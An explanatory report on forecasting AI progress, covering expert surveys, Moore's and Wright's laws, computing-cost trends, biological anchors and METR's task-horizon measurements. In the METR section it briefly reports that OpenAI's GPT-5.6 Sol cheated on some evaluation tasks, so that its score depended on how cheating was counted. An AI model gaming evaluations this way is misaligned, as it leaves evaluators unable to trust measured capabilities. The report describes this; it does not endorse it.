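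Open surveys have even less control over who takes part. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at an online survey from the year before in which anyone could make forecasts. The median participant expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030, 17 years earlier than the median researcher did in 2023. Some of the difference may come from who chose to take part, but cognitive tasks also exclude physical work such as plumbing and nursing, and the participants had seen two more years of progress. Their record gives some reason to take them seriously. As a group, they were about right on AI test scores for 2025, though they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue.

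### How the researchers' forecasts turned out

AI Impacts also asked when machines would reach 32 specific milestones, and the answers offer the best evidence of whether the researchers could forecast their own field. When Alexander graded the 2016 answers in 2023, he found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue. Only one result, machines' failure to beat people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90 percent confidence range.

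The 2022 answers were much less accurate. By the time he graded them, nine milestones had been reached, all before the median date, and researchers had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of coming so early. Some had already happened when the survey went out. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, though researchers had expected those to take four to ten years. The order in which researchers expected the milestones barely correlated with the order in which they came (0.1 to 0.2).

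The table gives Alexander's dates for results up to 2023 and adds two later results in mathematics.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
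| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture followed in May 2026. These results make the 2016 survey look less accurate than it did in 2023, when most of the milestones that could be graded were ones researchers had expected within ten years. Their forecast dates for the hardest intellectual tasks were 26 and 40 years too late. Simon and the RAND panel had given dates that were too early by similar amounts, so no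 constant correction would fix experts' forecasts.

The unmet milestones are harder to interpret. AI Impacts asked when a well-funded laboratory could reach each one within a year if it tried. Few laboratories were trying to win at Angry Birds, for example, and a forecast of what is feasible can stay unresolved for years because nobody tries.

Alexander's explanation for the contrast between the two surveys is that researchers may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem, and give roughly the same number whenever someone asks. This habit can produce good forecasts in one survey and poor ones in the next. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had been forecasting a fixed date and learned nothing new.

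### A panel that comes back

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel that restores part of the Delphi method. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry answer new questions every month and explain their answers in writing. So do superforecasters, who are selected for their record in scored forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total. AI Impacts had mostly polled new people each time, and only 45 of its roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. A stable panel makes it easier to tell whether experts have changed their minds or the survey has reached different experts.

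Many of the panel's questions ask for test scores a year or two ahead, so the forecasts can be checked quickly. Late in 2025 the median expert expected that in 2026 the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI systems' test results had exceeded most of the panel's near-term forecasts. These experts took more time over the questions than the researchers surveyed in 2022, but they also underestimated short-term progress. The institute asked the panel about longer timelines in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

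## Trend lines in the cost and power of computing

Rewording a survey question could move AI researchers' forecast dates by decades. A trend line relies less on opinion. The forecaster takes past data on something, such as the cost of a transistor, finds a rule that fits, and extends it. The forecaster must still choose what to measure and assume that the pattern will last.

Two rules have dominated forecasts of this kind. Under Moore's law, progress depends on time, and performance or cost changes by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, progress depends on how much of a product people have already made.

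### Moore's forecast for 1975

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Integrated circuits, which combine transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, were only a few years old and had to compete with circuits wired together from separate parts. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) therefore asked how many components a circuit should have to make each one as cheap as possible. Fitting more components onto the same silicon, in the same package, spread the cost over more of them. But a more complex circuit was more likely to contain a flaw that ruined it, so beyond some point the cost per component rose. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, and the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level.

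For his longer forecast, Moore drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The cheapest number of components had roughly doubled every year. In general:

*N = N₀ · 2^(t/d)*

Here N₀ is the starting number, t is the number of years since then, and d is the doubling time in years. One component in 1959, doubling every year, becomes 2¹⁶ or 65,536 in 1975, which Moore rounded to 65,000. He also checked that such a circuit was possible. With the precision manufacturers already had, 65,000 components would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and he did not expect them to overheat.

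Mollick (2006), a management scholar at MIT who traced the law's history, judges Moore's forecast quite accurate. Moore based it partly on inside knowledge, since his last data point was a product that Fairchild had not yet released. The evidence for the forecast's success is also weaker than it looks. Moore had predicted the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost per component, but his 1975 graph showed the most complex chips on sale. The graph also had no points for 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that few products in those years had come close to the potential limit, which means they would have fallen below the line.

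### The 1975 revision

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the chip on wiring and insulation.

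Moore thought that larger chips and finer lines would keep contributing at the same rate, but that clever design could add at most another factor of four because little wasted space was left. A 640-fold increase in 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years. He forecast that by the end of the decade the number of components would be doubling about every two years.

Moore predicted the new, slower rate correctly, but it began sooner than he expected. He had thought that charge-coupled devices, a very compact kind of memory chip, would sustain rapid growth for a few more years. They failed as computer memory because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost at once. Mollick calculated a doubling time of 26 months for memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

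The popular version of Moore's law puts the doubling time at 18 months. Moore denied ever having said that, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, and in his 1975 speech he gave a figure of two years. Writers have also applied the name to processor speed and to computing power per dollar, which need not grow at the same rate as the number of components on a chip. Mollick argues that the law looks so accurate partly because people kept changing what it meant.

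### Wright's law and the experience curve

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed the other rule in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. It is also called the experience curve:

*C = a · x^(−b)*

In the equation C = ax^(−b), C is the cost of a unit, x is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly costs fall. When x doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). If b is about 0.32, this factor is 0.80, so each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 1,024th about $11. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Unless output grows, each further 20 percent cut takes longer, because the next doubling requires making as many units as the company has ever made.

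The two rules sound like rival theories, but often nobody can tell them apart. Suppose that cost falls exponentially with time, as Moore's law says, and that cumulative production grows exponentially:

*C = A · e^(−mt) and x = B · e^(gt)*

*so e^t = (x/B)^(1/g), and therefore C = A · (x/B)^(−m/g)*

The last expression is Wright's law with b = m/g. A and B are the starting values of cost and production, and m and g are the rates at which cost falls and production grows. As long as production grows exponentially, the same data fit both rules.

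Moore's law predicts costs from the passage of time and Wright's law from cumulative production, so their forecasts differ when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every two years and each doubling has cut costs by 20 percent. If annual output then stops growing, Moore's law still predicts that costs will fall by 67 percent over the next ten years. Wright's law predicts a fall of less than 40 percent, because cumulative production now grows much more slowly. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a new technology. Under Wright's law, buying more of the technology now makes it cheaper sooner, while under Moore's law the government could wait, because costs would fall at the same rate anyway. Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not prove that production lowers costs, since lower prices also lead people to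 buy more.

### Testing the rules on other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy, computer hardware and beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule only to data from before a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology. A rule that made cost depend only on annual output did worse at short horizons. A formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

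*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one of the two rules predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Using both rules therefore gives little protection against error.

The tests also showed that computing is less unusual than people tend to think. Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in many industries, a pattern they quote Bill Gates as calling rare. Computer hardware improves much faster than they do. In the data Farmer and Lafond collected for *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year and the cost of most chemicals by less than 10 percent.

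### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond wanted forecasts that come with a range. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)*

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift), and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. In a random walk, the effect of a shock lasts and later shocks add to it, whereas in an ordinary trend line cost returns to the line after a bad year. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost, even if it lies off the old line.

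If the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, the typical error at a horizon of τ years is:

*K · √(τ + τ²/m)*

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which partly cancel one another. The second comes from a slight error in the estimated drift, which adds up every year. This second term becomes larger than the first once the forecast horizon is longer than the record the forecast is based on.

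Farmer and Lafond checked this with more than 6,000 hindcasts, which are forecasts of past values made using only earlier data, for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, mainly because one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. They corrected for this with a single number, the same for all technologies, that they chose to match the observed errors.

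Their data on the transistor can serve as an example. The record contains 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or about 0.86. The correction raises it to 1.15. Doubling that gives a 95 percent range of 2.3 either way on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of ten. For a batch of transistors that costs $100 at the start:

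| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $61 | $37 to $99 |
| 5 | $8.20 | $1.80 to $37 |
| 10 | $0.67 | $0.07 to $6.70 |

Even at the top of the range, the transistors would be 15 times cheaper after ten years, at $6.70. But the central forecast reaches that price in a little over five years, so someone who needed the transistors to cost $0.67 could wait years past the expected date.

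The true range is probably wider, because Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, for showing no significant cost improvement over the whole record. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power would fail to improve. Expert forecasts were also wrong, underestimating American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trend lines alongside expert opinion.

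### Nordhaus's history of computing costs

Economists want to know what a calculation costs, rather than how many components fit on a chip, which is what engineers count. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus estimated that cost from 1850 to 2006. His unit of computing power is a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. He compared this person with adding machines, early electronic computers and modern PCs, using whichever speed test suited the machines of each period, and linked the results into an index. To check the index, he had a PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct measure, and 410 billion times by the index.

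The inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all of the decline since the Second World War. The table shows Nordhaus's logarithmic rates as yearly percentage declines.

| Period | Average yearly fall in the cost of computing |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | less than 1% |
| 1945–1955 | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% |
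| 1985–1995 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

Costs were already falling quickly twenty years before Moore's article, on machines without integrated circuits. The table also shows how wrong a forecast based on a trend line can be. Someone who extended the record in 1940 would have expected almost no progress. Extending the slow rate of 1975–1985 for another decade would have overestimated the 1995 cost by a factor of nearly 200. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period.

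Government price indexes for computers fell much more slowly than Nordhaus's measure. One reason is that people buy whole computers. In late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop, and Nordhaus doubted that the other parts were getting cheaper as quickly. Economists who study the effect of computers on growth therefore have to decide which price to use.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record of computing costs to include new types of chip and cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet. They found that costs kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed.

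### From forecast to industry plan

Moore's forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling. That can't explain its early success, since Moore recalled of his 1975 revision, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". But Robert Noyce, another founder of Intel, reprinted Moore's graph in two widely read magazine articles in 1977, and companies began to treat the curve as a schedule. Mollick thinks foreign competition was critical in the early years. Memory chips from different makers were interchangeable, so buyers had little reason to choose a company that fell behind the curve and charged more.

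By the early 1990s the American chip industry had a written plan, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* describes how hundreds of engineers and scientists from companies, universities and government agreed on what chip making would require up to 2007. They set out the size of features on future chips, then wrote a separate roadmap for each technology needed to produce them. This solved a coordination problem, because a new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and testing equipment at the same time, and a supplier that is ready two years early has no customers.

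Chips then had features 0.5 micrometres wide, and the industry expected to reach 0.25 before the end of the decade, which it did. The roadmap also predicted no major physical limits for 15 to 20 years. This was right about size, but heat became a serious obstacle sooner. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster without using more power per unit of area, but this stopped being true in the mid-2000s. The processor in Nordhaus's 2005 Dell ran at three billion cycles a second, and desktop processors twenty years later seldom run at more than twice that speed. Designers instead put several processors on one chip and built specialised chips that do many simple calculations at once.

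IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls the law a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that engineers had to keep working to fulfil. The roadmap cannot be the whole explanation, because beer and chemicals also followed exponential curves without one. If planning made progress steadier, chips should show smaller random shocks, measured by K, than other technologies that improve as fast. Farmer and Lafond's figures give mixed evidence. The transistor had a K of 0.24, well below the roughly 0.40 that their general pattern implies for its rate of improvement. But memory chips, which were central to the industry's planning, had a K of 0.38, about what the pattern implies.

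Planning also could not keep the old method of shrinking transistors profitable. The final edition of the roadmap, which had by then become international, came out in 2016. According to the news site HPCwire, it forecast that conventional shrinking would reach an economic limit in 2021 but that Moore's law would continue by other means. The successor roadmap, IRDS's *More Moore* (2016), discusses stacking circuits in layers and using new materials. It also describes obstacles, including the exponential rise in the resistance of metal wires as they get thinner. Manufacturers have continued to make denser chips since 2021, partly by changing the shape of the transistor, and the name "Moore's law" has stayed in use even though its meaning has changed, as it did in 1975.

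### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

The most closely watched trend is now the price of the chips that train and run AI models, which some forecasters use to estimate when machines will match human abilities. The research institute Epoch AI combined sales and price data for 24 of these chips and found that the performance an average dollar bought grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

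In Nordhaus's terms, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about a third each year in Epoch AI's data, slightly faster than in 1965–1975 and clearly slower than in 1985–2006. The comparison is rough because Nordhaus mostly used the speed at which machines completed set tasks, while Epoch AI used the maximum speed on each chip's specification sheet.

The record covers only three years, and progress was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend line drawn in mid-2024 would therefore have looked very different from one drawn at the end of 2025. A longer comparison supports the three-year average, however. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is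 therefore about 37 times higher, which also works out at 49 percent a year.

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured chip speed without regard to price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) includes the purchase price but leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings.

AI users care more about the price of a result than the price of computing, and the price of a result has fallen much faster. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has dropped by a factor of about five to ten each year. Cheaper computing at Epoch AI's rate would account for a factor of only about 1.5. Better software and economic forces such as competition also contributed. The best available results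 have not become cheaper in the same way, because much recent progress has come from models that cost more to run.

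## Dating machine intelligence from computing power and task length

A trend line can predict what computing will cost in ten years, but not what anyone will be able to do with it. Forecasters who want a date for machine intelligence therefore add a step. They choose a quantity that grows steadily, such as computing power per dollar, decide what level of it would equal human ability, and read off the year in which the line reaches that level. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals:

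*time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)*

Forecasters can estimate the doubling time and the present level from data, but they have to judge the target, because nobody has yet built the machine in question. The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the target, which limits the effect of a poor judgement. If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI found for recent AI chips, a target ten times too low makes the forecast less than six years too early. A target a million times too low makes it 34 years too early, and estimates of the computing a mind needs have differed by more than a factor of a million.

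### Moravec scales up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain by scaling up from the retina, whose work he knew how to program. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. This assumes the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does, and that programmers could imitate it just as efficiently.

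In a paper from the same period, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s, and they do. A graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600 performs some 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to Moravec's 100 trillion instructions, although the units differ. By 2009 Moravec had become less confident, writing that home computers had reached only about 10,000 MIPS and would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. Grace (2015) knew of no evidence for the slowdown he described and found recent hardware prices in line with his earlier forecast.

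Grace also cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that emulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is 10,000 times Moravec's figure, an increase that would take 23 years at the recent rate of improvement. Both estimates could be right, because Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to copy a brain, while Moravec only wanted to match its behaviour.

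Moravec believed that AI programs improve as fast as researchers' hardware. He thought that Newell and Simon had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reach full intelligence through conscious reasoning alone, because most human skill is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second. In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose hardware he meant. Hanson said that progress might depend on the largest computer available to anyone, or on the median researcher's computer, in which case the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest.

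Events have supported the second reading. Companies trained the language models of the 2020s in expensive data centres rather than on cheap machines. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one takes much more, and the cost of training became the obstacle.

### Kurzweil's dates and how his predictions fared

Ray Kurzweil popularized the method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, was 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in about 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, which left roughly a decade to develop the software.

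In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil halved his estimate of the brain's computing power and added a second date, 2045. He calculated that by then $1,000 would buy as much computing power as ten billion human brains, and a trillion dollars' worth of such computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined. He called the resulting upheaval the Singularity.

Kurzweil's $1,000 computer did not arrive on time. A graphics card at that price in 2025 performed about 56 trillion ordinary operations a second, less than a hundredth of the speed he forecast, though it was several times faster in the less precise arithmetic that AI models use. His Turing test forecast has held up better, since GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute version four years early. That result does not settle the $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor,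 because the bet's rules require each judge to interview each candidate for two hours.

Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions can already be checked. He graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong rated only about 42 percent of the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true. A second group of volunteers rated about a quarter of the book's predictions for 2019 as true or weakly true, and more than half as plainly false.

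Kurzweil did well on things that follow from smaller and cheaper hardware, such as portable computers and wireless connections. He did worse when people also had to change their habits, as with his forecast that they would dictate most of their text by 2009. His record on adoption is therefore a poor guide to whether his dates for machine intelligence will hold, but it shows that he relied on hardware trends to predict things that depend on much more than hardware.

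### Cotra's biological anchors

Kurzweil derived a single date from a single estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, instead used a probability distribution to forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* retraces the calculation. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra set the target using several biological comparisons, or anchors. A low one was the computing a human brain does as a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, more than 10⁴⁰. Between them were estimates for training a network comparable to the brain, which depended on whether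 the network had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into one distribution.

She then projected how much computing the largest training run could use each year, given rising spending, falling prices and better algorithms. If a company could afford 10³⁰ operations in some year, and a quarter of her distribution lay below 10³⁰, the chance of a transformative model by that year was about 25 percent. Her estimate reached 50 percent in the early 2050s.

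That date now looks too late, mainly because effective computing, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, has grown faster than the model assumed. The odd-looking anchors mattered less. Cotra forecast spending and chip prices fairly well, but in 2025 John Crox checked a later version of the model against data from Epoch AI and found that effective computing had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold the models had assumed. The required increase of roughly twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than this calculation suggests because she expected growth to slow.

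Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent. She had warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year. She chose a slower rate because a general system seemed harder to improve than a program for one narrow test. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains.

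| Version | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | early 2050s |
| Cotra's revision, 2022 | 2040 |
| Tom Davidson's model, 2023, which lets AI speed up AI research | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates, 2025 | 2030 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought the biological anchors approach was unsound. He argued that engineers need not build a mind the way evolution did, and he expected somebody to discover a better method long before the 2050s. Progress has mostly come from enlarging and refining the methods of 2020, so no such discovery was needed, but he was right that 2050 was too late. In his 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that the 30-year median had influenced which research received money. A commenter who had worked at a laboratory funded by Open Philanthropy doubted that it made much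 difference to grants for technical research, and defended biological anchors as the worst way to forecast AI "except all those other approaches".

Yudkowsky's doubts about the anchors affect the forecast less than he expected, because the very high and very low anchors largely cancel out. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network learning tasks that take hours to days, hardly changes the median.

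The blogger Nostalgebraist made the more useful criticism that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers. Nostalgebraist was mainly worried about Moore's law and mentioned the guess about algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed that Cotra had given the target a wide distribution but treated core growth variables as fixed values. This leaves out forecast errors, which Farmer and Lafond found grow the further ahead one forecasts. As a result, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

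### METR's task horizons

Cotra had to guess how much computing power would produce a given ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the ability itself. It uses a model's task horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

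METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks that a computer can score. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

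*P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has a 50 percent chance of success on a one-hour task, an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 99 percent chance on a 36-second task. The curve describes average success at each task length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

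METR published its first results in March 2025, using models released since 2019. According to the blog emptysqua.re, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every seven months. Measuring this trend doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power in MIPS, but forecasters who use it to date human-level AI must still choose what task length counts as human-level.

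In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks. On this set, the doubling time since 2019 was almost unchanged at 196.5 days, or six and a half months, but for models released since 2023 it was 130.8 days, a little over four months. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

The same month, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95 percent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest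 tasks, so METR had few failures left from which to estimate an upper limit. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). In the latest update, November's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

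### From one hour to one working month

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was close to an hour in early 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, and log₂ 167 is about 7.4, so the horizon must double about 7.4 times to reach a working month. At seven months per doubling, this takes 52 months and ends in the middle of 2029, while at four months per doubling it takes 30 months and ends in September 2027.

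| Target, starting from one hour | Doublings | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours), 50% success | 5.3 | 37 months | 21 months |
| Working month (167 hours), 50% success | 7.4 | 52 months | 30 months |
| Working month, 80% success | 9.4 | 66 months | 38 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 11.0 | 77 months | 44 months |

The third row assumes that the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one, as in the example with β = 1. Changing the doubling time moves the date for a working month by 22 months, about as much as raising the target from a month to a year. Errors in the starting point matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that uncertainty about human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would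 move the dates by five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though it could be wrong if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks.

The four-month line has been more accurate so far. Starting from one hour in March 2025, it predicts about 7 hours for February 2026, while the seven-month line predicts about 3. The bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, well above the seven-month line.

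### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that they involve no other people or AI agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. He also considers the human sample too small and too closely connected to METR. METR concedes much of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It also likens its human times to those of a new hire, since someone who already knows a project would often be faster.

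Companies have begun to publish figures on their own work that allow a rough check on such forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

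In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used such data to calculate horizons at 80 percent success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI has lengthened much more slowly than METR's trend.

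The amount of progress measured depends heavily on the reliability required. Applying METR's curve to OpenAI's four success rates, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50 percent horizon of roughly 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. This horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range METR found. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 17 minutes. Agents at OpenAI had become much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones. These figures are rough because there are only two data points for each month, and the kinds of task researchers gave to agents may also have changed. But an employer who needs dependable work would have seen much less progress than one who can check the results and discard the failures.

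METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the length of the tasks machines can complete varies widely between fields. A forecast for all work needs more than the trend for software tasks, because the slowest fields determine when a machine can do everything.

### When the trend bends

All these forecasts assume that growth will continue at some known rate. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the records from 2019 to early 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential anyway. That is a good reason not to predict when a slowdown will come, but it doesn't rule one out, and companies cannot keep increasing their spending on computing severalfold every few years forever.

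The trend can also accelerate. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so help to train the model. It cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

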